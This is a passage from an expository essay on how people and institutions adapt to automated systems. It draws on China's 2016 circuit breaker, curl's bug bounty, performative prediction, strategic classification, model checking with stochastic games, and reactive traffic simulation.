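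Short trials are likely to miss extra risk-taking, because people need time to learn how careful a system is. A pedestrian doesn't know that the first driverless car she meets will brake, but after fifty crossings she may count on it. Engineers can model such encounters as a game. Rule changes provide even less data. Seattle tightened its handling of burglar alarms three times in twenty years, which is too few events to fit a reliable curve. A model of the next change will therefore mostly be a written account of who decides and what would persuade them.

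### The Chinese circuit breaker

A stock-market circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far, to give investors time to think. China introduced one for Shanghai and Shenzhen at the start of 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, a move of more than 5% in the CSI 300 share index in a day stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of more than 7% stopped it for the rest of the day.

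The rule first applied on Monday 4 January, when the index was down 7% by 13:33 and trading ended for the day (HKEX, *關於實施指數熔斷的公告*, 2016). Before the market opened the next morning, Deng Ge, spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission, answered critics who blamed the breaker. He said that it had helped to calm the market and that investors would gradually adapt to a new rule (reprinted in full in Science and Technology Daily, *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制*, 2016). On Thursday trading ended for the day at 09:58 (HKEX, *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement*, 2016). The German broadcaster DW reported that, after the 15-minute pause that morning, investors took only one minute to push the index from the first limit to the second. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, on its fourth day.

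Suppose the index is down 5.5% and an investor needs cash today. If the fall reaches 7%, she cannot sell until tomorrow, so she sells now. Her sale pushes the fall closer to 7%, which gives the next investor more reason to sell. SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* quotes the commission's suspension statement, which called this a "magnet effect". According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the commission still denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump and said only that its harm had outweighed its benefit.

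Nobody can observe the same week without the breaker, so economists have to construct the comparison. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled investors who know that a halt may come. They compared markets with and without a breaker to isolate its effect, as MIT Sloan explains. In the model, prices swing more and trading surges near the limit, which makes a halt more likely. The breaker can help or harm investors, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risks or out of irrational speculation. In *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao examined 4 and 7 January and concluded that the halts delayed the market in finding a price and contributed to volatility. Researchers still disagree about whether a magnet effect operated between China's two limits, and two days of trading provide little evidence.

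The case matters for testing even if the effect was small. No investor in the records from December 2015 feared being locked in by this rule, and a simulation in which investors responded only after a halt would have shown the breaker calming the market. A robotaxi company could have the same problem if it announced that it would stop taking bookings whenever 500 cars were waiting for remote assistance, because passengers who saw the number approach 500 might hurry to book.

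### The curl bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over networks. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. From April 2019 the project paid outsiders who found security flaws, and it took their reports through a platform called HackerOne. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had turned out to be real, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. Many people were sending in plausible reports that AI had written, and the maintainers lost hours refuting them. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), on his blog daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg announced that payments would stop on 31 January.

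Stenberg suspected that the money was attracting the bad reports. But other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no comparable rise, so money cannot be the whole explanation. Reports fell substantially after the project stopped paying, but it had moved from HackerOne to another platform at the same time, so he could not tell which change had caused the fall. The new platform proved unsuitable, and the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the rewards (daniel.haxx.se, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

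The reports then returned in greater numbers and were much better. By the time daniel.haxx.se published *The pressure*, more than one was arriving each day, twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg credited improved AI tools, and maintainers of several other projects described the same change, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. A real vulnerability can take more work than a false one, since somebody has to write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. The project therefore accepted no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts (daniel.haxx.se, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). From 26 October it required people to file reports of low or medium severity in public. In the announcement, which appears alongside daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg conceded that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit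 those flaws. He attributed the change entirely to the flood of reports and warned that further measures might follow.

A company that builds a bug-finding agent would probably validate it by the share of its reports that maintainers confirm. In 2025 that measure would have revealed a problem. By June 2026 it could have looked excellent, and the project still closed the channel. The total number of reports from everybody mattered, compared with the hours a few maintainers could work. The same comparison applies to the queue for remote assistance, but here no single developer controls the number of requests or can even see it.

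Closing a channel also removes the evidence of what went wrong. An agent that learns from maintainers' verdicts would have received none from curl in July, and its developer might have read the silence as an absence of complaints. However, the maintainers' commitments limit how far they can restrict reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejected the suggestion that the project ignore AI-assisted reports. He wrote that these reports are typically accurate, and that ignoring them would leave users exposed and break obligations to paying customers. A realistic model of curl would therefore include pauses, delays and public filing, but would treat permanent refusal as unlikely.

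### The Lucas critique

Investors in Shanghai and bug hunters on HackerOne both changed their behaviour when the rules changed, so records from before the change were a poor guide to what they did afterwards. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that, in general, a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people take the policy into account when they act. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, calls this critique a turning point in macroeconomics and traces the worry behind it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false.

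Suppose a city inspects restaurants at random and finds that those with many online complaints have dirtier kitchens. The city then decides to inspect only the restaurants with many complaints. Owners now have a reason to get complaints deleted, so complaints become a less reliable sign of a dirty kitchen, even though the original data was correct.

The critique does not establish how much a relation will change. It might change little if owners find it too much trouble to get complaints removed. One remedy is to model what the policy does not alter, such as what owners want and the money and effort each option takes, and to work out their behaviour from that.

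### Strategic classification

Computer scientists took this approach to gaming. Hardt and colleagues introduced strategic classification in 2016, according to Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a review of the field. A decision-maker publishes a rule f. Each applicant starts with features x, such as a test score, and can change them to x̂ at a cost. The applicant chooses the x̂ that makes

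value(x̂; f) − cost(x, x̂)

as large as possible. The decision-maker anticipates this and looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the features people submit after they have adapted.

Suppose a regulator wants to license only robotaxi companies whose emergency handling deserves at least 60 points on a test. A licence is worth 10 to a company. Rehearsing for the test costs 1 for each point it adds to the score, and does not improve the company's conduct on the street. If the pass mark is 60, a company that deserves 52 will spend 8 on rehearsal and pass. If the regulator raises the mark to 70, only companies that deserve at least 60 will pass. A company that deserves 60 can break even by spending 10 to gain the points it lacks, while one that deserves 59 would have to spend 11 for a licence worth 10.

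The remedy also harms some good companies. Every good company with a true score between 60 and 70 has to pay for useless rehearsal. A company that pays 2 a point for rehearsal instead of 1 can afford only 5 points, so it will fail with a true score of 63. Podimata notes that most early models gave everyone the same costs, and that later ones allow people to differ. Hardt and colleagues showed that a decision-maker can efficiently compute nearly optimal rules when the cost of changing features is the price of the final features minus the price of the original ones. They also proved that learning such a rule can be impossible when costs can take any form.

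The regulator should not suppress every response to its test. In Podimata's example, a student who changes schools to get a better class rank is gaming the admissions rule, but one who studies more becomes a better candidate. The difference is whether the changed feature causes the quality the decision-maker cares about. Under California's 30-second rule for emergency calls, hiring more staff is an improvement and playing a recording is gaming, but both produce the same answering time.

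These models also require the decision-maker to know how burdensome each option is for people. Researchers have measured this in a field experiment in Kenya. Most of the models also assume that people fully know the rule and choose the best response to it. Podimata calls the assumption of full knowledge far from the truth. Newer models assume that people have only partial information, but none has become standard.

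### Performative prediction

Often nobody knows the costs and motives well enough to derive the response. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, therefore describe only its result, and strategic classification becomes a special case. Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model and z for one observation. D(θ) is the distribution of observations that arises when people use the model with settings θ, and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

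PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

The performative optimum is the θ with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a θ that has the lowest average loss of any model on D(θ). Retraining at a stable point gives the same model back each time. That model may still be far from the optimum, because a different model would have brought about different data.

Suppose a city forecasts θ safety violations per district each month, and inspectors concentrate on districts with high forecasts. Because of their visits, violations average

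10 − 0.5θ.

Each month the city retrains by replacing its forecast with the latest average. If it starts by forecasting 0, inspectors stay away and there are 10 violations. It then forecasts 10, and there are 5. The next forecasts are 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and later ones settle at about 6.67, the solution of θ = 10 − 0.5θ. Each forecast is half as far from the solution as the one before, and on the opposite side of it.

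If inspectors respond more strongly, violations might average 10 − 1.2θ, or zero if that is negative. A forecast of 0 again leads to 10 violations, so the next forecast is 10. That leads to no violations, so the next forecast is 0, and the forecasts keep alternating between 0 and 10. A stable forecast exists at about 4.55, but retraining from 0 never reaches it, because each new forecast overshoots it by 1.2 times the previous error until the count hits zero.

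The general result is that retraining converges to a stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The shift is the smallest average distance that observations must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The number γ describes how sharply the average loss curves upwards as θ moves away from its best value, so a larger γ means that the data constrain the model more tightly. The number β limits how much the slope of the loss with respect to θ can change when an observation moves by one unit. With the loss ½(z − θ)², both γ and β equal 1, and the threshold is 1. The sensitivity was 0.5 for the first group of inspectors and 1.2 for the second.

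Above the threshold the guarantee no longer holds, though a different updating procedure may still work. If the second city moves its forecast only halfway towards each new average, the forecast goes from 0 to 5, then 4.5, and settles at about 4.55. Perdomo and colleagues also study a gradual method, in which the team adjusts the model in small steps. The people who approve such a system therefore need to verify the retraining schedule too, since the same model and the same inspectors can produce either a steady forecast or endless swings.

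### Stable, well calibrated and still bad

The first city's forecast of 6.67 violations per district is accurate. If the city had forecast 12, there would have been only 4. Its loss function measured only forecasting error, so retraining did not tend to reduce violations. Publishing 12 would be a poor remedy, because inspectors who noticed the exaggeration would stop relying on the forecasts. It would be better to decide separately how many inspections each district needs.

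A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one either. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The performative optimum forecasts 83%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. It overstates the chance of heads, but its average squared error is slightly lower because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

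A stable point can even be the worst model available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves this with a formula that can describe a robotaxi company working with a fire department. The company puts in effort θ, between 0 and 1, and the department responds with effort z = 0.75θ. The company's net benefit is θz − ½θ², where the first term is the gain from joint work and the second is the burden of the company's effort. At full effort, the net benefit is 0.25. But an analyst who treats last year's z of 0.75 as fixed will calculate that the best effort is 0.75. When the company cuts back to that level, the department cuts back too, and the net benefit falls to 0.14. The next recalculation gives an effort of 0.56 and a net benefit of 0.08. The process converges on the stable point, where effort is zero and the net benefit is also zero, its lowest possible value.

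Each step in this decline was the best fit to the latest data. The sensitivity was 0.75, below the convergence threshold of 1, so retraining was guaranteed to converge, and it converged to the worst model. In this example, that happens whenever ε exceeds γ/(2β), half the convergence threshold. Miller and colleagues show that below this lower threshold, and with a further condition on how the data shift, the performative risk is bowl-shaped, which makes the optimum much easier to find.

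Calibration fails in a similar way. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always achieve this, however people respond to the forecasts, as long as the outcomes stay within a fixed range. He also proves that a forecaster can pass every such check and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose lenders trust a ratings agency so completely that a small firm fails with exactly the probability the agency publishes. If the agency publishes 50% for every firm, its ratings cause half of them to fail, and it is perfectly calibrated even though it cannot tell which ones will fail. It could have predicted every outcome correctly by publishing either 0% for every firm, in which case none would have failed, or 100%, in which case all of them would have.

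*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of 84 works, describes hospital models that predict which patients will die. If a model predicts a high risk of death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then counts as a correct prediction. An auditor who only compared predictions with outcomes would not detect this problem.

Miller and colleagues propose learning the reaction before choosing the model. The city could publish a forecast of 2 in some districts and 8 in similar ones. It would see about 9 violations in the first group and 6 in the second, infer the line 10 − 0.5θ, and then choose the θ that best served its purpose. This method needs a deliberate experiment and a correct guess about the shape of the reaction, because the city can't tell from forecasts between 2 and 8 how inspectors would react to a forecast of 20.

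### Institutions that react late, in jumps and by bargaining

The theory suits large numbers of people who each respond a little, such as loan applicants or drivers choosing a route. It suits institutions less well. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Seattle's police broke the equivalent assumption about alarms, since the same motion sensor could bring an officer in 2003 but not in 2025.

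Late reactions can create a false stable point. Suppose the first city's inspectors look at the forecasts only in January, when they plan their routes for the year. The city starts in February with a forecast of 0, finds 10 violations, and forecasts 10 for March. That forecast stays correct through December, so a trial that ended then would make the model look stable and accurate. In January the inspectors act on the forecast of 10, and violations drop to 5. The sequence is the same as before, but each step takes a year.

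A natural fix is to let the data depend on their own past as well as on the model, for instance with D(t+1) = T(D(t), θ(t)), where T describes how conditions change from one period to the next. Slow reactions are not always harmful in this setup. If violations in the second city moved only halfway towards their new level each month, the swings would die out just as they did when the city retrained in half-steps. But the developer has to observe the institution long enough to estimate T, which could take decades for a police department.

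When the reaction jumps, the sensitivity ε has no finite value. Suppose the inspectorate sends extra staff to any district with a forecast above 6, so that violations average 4 there and 10 elsewhere. No single forecast is correct, because a forecast of 6 or less leads to 10 violations and a higher one leads to 4. Retraining therefore alternates between the two. Perdomo's 2025 result covers this case because it does not require the reaction to be smooth, and it allows the forecaster to randomise. The forecaster could publish a number just below 6 for a third of districts, chosen by lot, and a number just above 6 for the others. Violations would average (10 + 4 + 4)/3 = 6, which matches the forecasts overall but not within either group. These forecasts are calibrated on average but of little use to a resident, whose district has either 4 violations or 10.

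Other researchers model adaptation as a list of possible moves, each with a cost, instead of as smooth adjustment. Podimata calls this a manipulation graph. It suits an organisation with a few distinct options, such as keeping a bounty, dropping it or pausing all reports. The analyst still has to think of every option in advance, including ones few people would expect, such as a month-long summer holiday.

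Bargaining is the hardest reaction to model, because it depends on what the developer offers in return. In July the curl maintainers kept answering paying customers and told everyone else that a support contract would get an emergency report read sooner. So how long the channel stayed closed depended on whether the reporter would pay, as well as on the reports. In the repeated versions of strategic classification that Podimata describes, the decision-maker can change the rule every round, but people only choose their best response to the current rule. They don't threaten, make offers or hold out for better terms. Perdomo's method allows any form of response to a forecast, but the response has to stay the same from one case to the next, and people's features can't change because of the forecasts.

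For a single institution, a threshold and some direct questions are usually more useful than an estimated slope. A developer of bug-finding agents could compare the number of open reports with the number a project closes each week, and slow down well before the project falls behind. What the institution expects may also be public. In the autumn of 2026, Stenberg published advice that people who report flaws to open-source projects should open with a short explanation written by a human, include code that reproduces the problem, supply a patch if they can, and ask the maintainers how they would like to receive any further findings, perhaps at a slow pace. An engineer could turn most of this advice into testable requirements in an afternoon.

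## Proving properties against people who choose their actions

An engineer can test a bug-finding agent on a thousand sample projects and still miss the one sequence of events in which it floods a maintainer with reports. Model checking covers every sequence that its model allows. Engineers describe the system and its surroundings as a finite set of states, list the steps that can lead from one state to another, and write the requirement in a formal language. A program then searches all the paths through the states and prints any path that violates the requirement.

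The formal language is usually a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) to ordinary logic. For a robotaxi at a dark traffic signal, a requirement might be

G(car asks for confirmation → F car leaves the junction),

which means that whenever the car asks, it later leaves. If the model allows staff to fall behind indefinitely, the checker will print a path in which the car asks, no answer comes and the car never moves. Testers would have found this only if somebody had thought of withholding the answer.

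Each yes-or-no fact in the model doubles the number of states, so 30 such facts produce more than a billion states. Engineers therefore leave out most of the world, and the result depends heavily on what they assume about the people who remain in the model.

### A crossing where pedestrians learn

The transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball suggested in 2018 that pedestrians and driverless cars in effect play a game at crossings. The following version uses invented numbers. The car always yields to anyone who steps out, and it needs six clear seconds to get through. Pedestrians arrive independently, on average one every two seconds. The requirement is that the car gets through within 30 seconds at least nine times in ten.

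The most cautious assumption is that pedestrians may do anything. A pedestrian could then stand in the road all day, so the requirement fails for every car that yields. This false alarm would reject good and bad designs alike. But some safety requirements can still hold under this assumption. If engineers prove that the car never starts moving while its sensors detect someone in front of it, whatever pedestrians do, no change in pedestrians' behaviour can invalidate the proof.

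Engineers can instead give pedestrians fixed probabilities, taken from records. Suppose that one in five used to step out in front of human drivers. Someone then steps out 0.1 times a second on average, and the chance that six given seconds are clear is

e^(−0.1 × 6) = 0.55.

Once everyone has learned that the car yields, they all step out. The rate rises to 0.5 a second, and the chance falls to e^(−0.5 × 6) = 0.05.

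| Share who step out | Chance that six given seconds are clear | Average time to get through | Chance of getting through within 30 seconds | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.55 | 8 seconds | over 99% | Holds |
| 50% | 0.22 | 14 seconds | 93% | Holds |
| 100% | 0.05 | 38 seconds | 53% | Fails |

The car is the same in every row. A proof based on the old 20% would contain no error, but it would falsely reassure people after a few months of service.

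As a compromise, engineers can let the probabilities vary within stated limits and check the worst case. *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (2025) develops the mathematics for probabilities known only through linear constraints, but leaves the software to future work. If between 20% and 50% of pedestrians step out, the worst case is 93%, which meets the requirement, but the engineers still have to justify the 50% upper limit.

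They can also model what pedestrians want. Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 by waiting, 100 by being hit, and nothing by crossing at once if the car stops. She gains by stepping out if she believes the chance that the car will fail to stop is below 1%. Few people are that confident in a human driver, but many could become that confident in a car that always stops. This model predicts the last row of the table before anyone has observed it. However, it can raise a false alarm if many people wait out of courtesy, and can miss a real danger if some step out for fun in front of cars they do not trust.

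### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers rarely need a complete model of everyone outside the system. With assume-guarantee reasoning, they apply Farrell and colleagues' pattern of assumptions and guarantees to one part at a time, then check separately whether the neighbouring parts satisfy each assumption.

Suppose a robotaxi is guaranteed to leave a junction within 40 seconds if remote staff answer within 20. The staff can answer within 20 seconds if they receive at most 80 requests a minute. Together, these results prove that every car leaves within 40 seconds as long as the fleet sends at most 80 requests a minute. Neither result shows that requests will stay within that limit, so this remains an assumption about the city's power supply and the size of the fleet.

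Circular assumptions are a danger. A company may prove that stalled cars leave the junction by assuming that police move them, while the city's emergency plan assumes that the company moves them. Both arguments could be valid given their assumptions, but a stalled car would stay in the junction because nobody would move it.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) apply the method to software that makes high-level decisions for rescue robots, satellites and cruise control. They separate this software from the continuous control of motors and brakes, then check it against every combination of information it could receive, which requires no model of how the world produces that information. They then add explicit logical statements about the world and derive further results from them. Where possible, they check the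 program itself by running all its possible executions. This is slower than checking a simplified model but avoids the risk that the model differs from the code.

This approach proves a weaker property, replacing "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent never believes that something bad happens". A car that drives over a fire hose because it mistook the hose for a shadow would satisfy this. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, defend the choice by arguing that people judge each other in a similar way, considering someone's conduct safe if he competently made the safest decision he could with the information he had. The approach also distinguishes a system that knowingly chose danger from one that had poor information about its surroundings. That distinction helps an investigator, but a fire chief with a burst hose cares about the damage. The method also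 needs a decision-making component with explicit beliefs and goals, which a car controlled by a single neural network lacks.

### Stochastic games

In a stochastic game, players choose actions in each state, and those choices and chance together determine the next state. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) describes version 3.0 of PRISM-games, a tool that checks requirements against such games. One example requirement is that a vehicle's software can always stop the vehicle safely with probability at least 0.99, whatever other road users do. Checking this requirement means treating other road users as opponents, while events such as brake failure can have fixed probabilities.

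Earlier versions handled only players who took turns and whose goals were directly opposed. Version 3.0 also allows players to act at the same time and to pursue different goals that may partly overlap, like those of a city and a taxi company. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Some equilibria depend on threats that a player wouldn't carry out. A taxi company might keep its cars out of a district because the city threatens to revoke its permit after a single stalled car, but the city might never do so if residents rely on the taxis. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) studies the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept that excludes such threats by requiring the players' strategies to remain an equilibrium after any possible history. PRISM-games uses this concept.

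The tool also has to choose among equilibria, and it can pick the one with the highest total benefit to the players, which may be the wrong one for safety. In the crossing game, suppose an ordinary driver can also choose, with a penalty of 1 for stopping and 1,000 for hitting someone. Neither player can gain by changing if the pedestrian waits and he drives on, or if she steps out and he stops. In a third equilibrium, she steps out once in 1,000 encounters and he fails to stop once in 100, so one encounter in 100,000 ends in a collision. The players' combined penalty is 2 in this equilibrium and 1 in either of the others, so a search for the highest total benefit would miss the only equilibrium with collisions.

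Computing equilibria is slow. In one family of test games, Kwiatkowska and colleagues needed about 8 seconds to solve a two-player game with 12 actions per player, using the faster of two solvers. With 16 actions per player, the game had 103 equilibria and took almost 13 minutes. When players have different goals, the checker may have to solve a game like this for every state, many times over. Their equilibrium method also allows only two players or two coalitions, so a model with a city, a taxi company and pedestrians would have to combine two of them into one side, although their interests differ.

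### Rational verification

Rational verification checks whether a requirement holds in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium. In *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) argue that a checker should ignore paths on which people act against their own goals. For example, it would ignore a path on which a pedestrian stands in the road all day, unless her goal is to block traffic.

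With the ordinary driver, the requirement "the car gets through without stopping" holds in some equilibria but fails when the pedestrian steps out and the driver stops. If a car programmed to always yield replaces the driver, each encounter is safer, but the pedestrian's best choice is to step out, so the requirement fails in every equilibrium.

Proving that a property holds in some equilibrium shows only that things could go well. A regulator should normally want proof that it holds in every equilibrium, and should also check that an equilibrium exists, since a claim about every equilibrium is trivially true when there are none. EVE, which Gutierrez and colleagues built, can check all three. It covers only deterministic strategies, so it too would miss the crossing equilibrium with occasional collisions.

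In the general problem, players' goals can be any formula in linear temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually" used above. The worst-case running time is then doubly exponential, or roughly 2^(2^n) steps for an input of size n. An input of size 3 would take 256 steps, and one of size 5 about 4 billion. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) shows that some restrictions on the goals reduce this time. One restriction, called GR(1), allows only goals of the form "if these things keep happening, then those things keep happening", such as "if police keep answering calls, then stalled cars keep leaving the junction". Another gives each player a number in each state, and the player's goal is to maximise the long-run average of those numbers.

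| Players' goals | Requirement | Cost of checking for some equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Any temporal formula | Any temporal formula | Doubly exponential time |
| GR(1) | Any temporal formula | Polynomial memory, possibly exponential time |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time if the number of players is fixed |
| Average payoff | Any temporal formula | Polynomial memory, possibly exponential time |
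| Average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete: easy to confirm a solution, probably hard to find one |

All these results assume that every player sees the whole state of the game. When players have imperfect information and there are more than two of them, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer it in every case. In December 2025, San Francisco's officials could not see Waymo's queue of requests, and Waymo could not see which streets every fire crew needed. An accurate model of their interaction would therefore be a game with imperfect information, and including the state regulator would bring it to three players.

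In practice, the tools have handled small systems. Gutierrez and colleagues tested EVE in 2020 on servers that alternate between answering customers and exchanging updates. With six servers and 64 states, checking whether a requirement held in at least one equilibrium took about ten minutes, and checking whether it held in every equilibrium took six. With seven servers, both checks exceeded the two-hour limit. EVE could still establish that an equilibrium existed for eight servers, with 256 states and 6,561 transitions, in 78 minutes. For a voting procedure with eight participants but only nine states, both checks finished in under 13 minutes. Models of these sizes could represent a few agencies with a handful of options each, but not every pedestrian on a crowded street.

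Software agents built on language models raise another problem, because developers do not write down the agents' strategies. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports finding no earlier work that used formal multi-agent verification to check whether such agents follow a negotiation protocol. It proposes checking each message against fixed rules as the agents run. This can catch a forbidden offer, but it cannot prove that permitted offers will never lead to a bad outcome.

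### Writing rules and sanctions into the model

Engineers can represent a rule by the states, actions or sequences of events that violate it. A car standing in a fire lane is a forbidden state, and driving past a police officer's raised hand is a forbidden action. California's two-minute limit for sending cars out of a closed area applies to a sequence of events, because a violation depends on when the city's message arrived. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, survey these forms and note that more expressive rules are generally harder to verify.

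Designers can enforce a rule by making violations impossible, which is called regimentation. They model this by deleting the forbidden step, which has the same effect as a fence beside the crossing. Alternatively, they can keep the step and attach a sanction to it. The checker can then determine whether enforcing the rules would give the system a desired property it lacks, which Alechina and colleagues call the norm verification problem.

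Sanctions work only if someone observes the violation. Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 unit of utility by waiting for a driverless car to pass, and 20 by being fined for stepping out in front of it. If officers catch every offender, nobody gains by stepping out, and the car gets through. If they catch 3%, the expected loss from the fine is 0.6, less than the loss from waiting, so pedestrians who trust the car to stop will still step out. The fine deters them only if officers catch more than 5% of offenders. A model in which every violation leads to a fine would therefore prove that the car gets through, even if the real detection rate is too low for that to be true.

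Formal models of organisations describe roles instead of named people. They specify who may give which orders, what each role obliges its holder to do, and who may impose a sanction. They can also specify what counts as an official act. For example, a message through the approved electronic system counts as closing an area, but a telephone call to a driver may not. Designers use such models when a system open to many participants must have certain properties but the participants should keep some freedom.

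The norm verification problem takes the rules and their enforcement as given, but enforcement also depends on people's choices. Officers who spend their evenings moving robotaxis have less time to fine pedestrians, and a city council can repeal an unpopular fine. If the proof depends on the fine, the model should include the option of not enforcing it.

### Slow accumulation

Institutions may change through many small steps, each of them reasonable. In *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, Basir (2026) proposes verifying that no sequence of such steps can reach an unacceptable condition. Basir uses a Petri net, a diagram in which events, called transitions, add tokens to places or remove them. The designer declares certain combinations of tokens forbidden and checks whether any sequence of events can produce them.

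One of his examples is a public agency that uses software to score benefit claims or immigration cases. Officers find it quicker to follow the score, so they override it less often. Managers conclude the software is reliable and reduce the number of reviewers. The software later learns from cases it helped to decide.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency starts with ten reviewers. Every quarter in which overrides are rare, it moves one reviewer to other work and makes one more procedure depend on the score. The designer forbids having fewer than three reviewers while at least six procedures depend on the score. After eight such quarters, the agency has two reviewers and eight such procedures. No single quarter looks alarming, but a reachability check finds this sequence before the agency begins. The designer can then add a condition that blocks any transfer when only three reviewers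 remain, and prove that the forbidden combination is unreachable.

Basir also applies the idea to adaptive traffic lights, where the forbidden combination is long queues, heavy reliance on automatic control, and too little capacity to give emergency vehicles priority. He gives no thresholds for any of the three, and he only sketches proofs of his theorems and reports no experiments. He claims that ordinary state-based models obscure accumulation, but concedes that engineers can add memory to the state. In the benefits example, two counters in a standard model checker would do the same job.

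A more serious difficulty is that whoever builds the net may not control every transition in it. An agency can program its staffing system to block the transfer of a reviewer, but its managers can change the program, and Basir's framework allows legitimate authorities to revise the net. An alarm company has even less control. It could include a transition for "police stop responding to unverified alarms", but it could not prevent the police from doing so.

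### The proof covers the model

Critics can therefore object that proving a property of a model of an institution does not prove it of the institution itself. Fisher and colleagues agree that nobody can have a precise model of the real world. The usual reply is that a proof shows which assumption needs monitoring, and the crossing example supports this. Repeating the calculation for different shares of pedestrians shows that the requirement holds up to about 55% and fails above roughly 56%.

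The calculation also suggests that the number of people stepping out per second is a better measure than the share who do, because the result depends only on that rate. The limit is about 0.28 people per second. If the number of pedestrians doubled, the car would fail once about 28% stepped out, and a company that watched only the share could miss the problem. The company should therefore record the rate as its assumption, perhaps with a review at 0.2. Leahy and colleagues would like autonomous systems to detect when changes in their surroundings have weakened their verification, but they acknowledge that a system able to re-verify itself would need verification too.

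The reply works for assumptions written down as a number or a formula, but it is much weaker for actions nobody modeled, such as the curl maintainers' month-long pause. Dennis and colleagues point out that assumptions can be so deeply embedded in a model that even its builders may not notice them.

Analysts can look for some of these omissions by giving every institution in the model an extra action, "stops cooperating", and running the checker again. For a robotaxi company, the property "stalled cars eventually leave the junction" would fail if police could refuse to move them, unless the company had its own recovery crews. "The car never starts moving while its sensors detect someone in front of it" would still hold. The company would know which of its proofs depend on the police, and could ask them how long they expect to keep helping.

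## Simulating people and institutions, and checking the simulation

Model checkers can cover every sequence of events among a few agencies, but not on a crowded street. A simulation can include thousands of pedestrians, callers or officials because it follows only one possible course of events at a time. Engineers can run it again with different random draws, but they give up complete coverage. The results depend on how the simulated people behave, so engineers have to validate that behavior too.

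### Replayed traffic and reacting traffic

The simplest way to put people into a simulation is to replay a recording. A car drives through a city and records the movements of everyone around it. Engineers later test new driving software in the recorded scene, while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. This works only while the new software drives almost exactly as the old software did.

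Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 15 metres a second, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The new software detects a child near the kerb and slows the car by 5 metres a second every second. The car behind doesn't slow, because the car in front didn't brake in the recording. After t seconds it has closed the gap by ½ × 5 × t² metres, so it hits the car in front after 2.8 seconds. The test records a crash that most drivers would have avoided.

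Replay can also hide danger. A pedestrian who waited at the kerb in the recording will wait in every replay, even if the new software yields to everyone and real pedestrians would soon stop waiting. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) adds that replayed road users seem far more aggressive than real ones, because they never leave their recorded path. Developers still use such tests. *SimWAM* (2026), which presents a new driving model, reports results on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other road users do not react.

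In a reactive simulation, the program loads a map, the traffic signals and about a second of recorded movement. The software under test uses this scene to choose its next position. Each simulated road user also chooses one, without access to the others' choices for that step. The program then moves everyone forward by a tenth of a second and gives them the updated scene. The Waymo challenge repeats this step 80 times to simulate eight seconds of traffic. The program then reruns the scene from the same starting moment with new random numbers, because a driver may take a gap one time and leave it the next.

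Montali and colleagues set two conditions for a reactive simulation. Every road user must observe the updated scene at every step, and the code for the test car must be separate from the code for everyone else. Otherwise engineers could not swap in different driving software and see how the other road users respond.

### Agent-based models with written rules

In an agent-based model, modellers write a decision rule for each simulated person or office, and the program works out what happens when they all follow their rules. A simulated police dispatcher might send a car unless more than 95% of last month's alarm calls were false. A real dispatcher can read that rule and point out what is wrong with it. The main drawback, which *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) calls a knowledge bottleneck, is that modellers have to anticipate every factor that matters, such as staff shortages, because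 the simulation leaves out any they forget.

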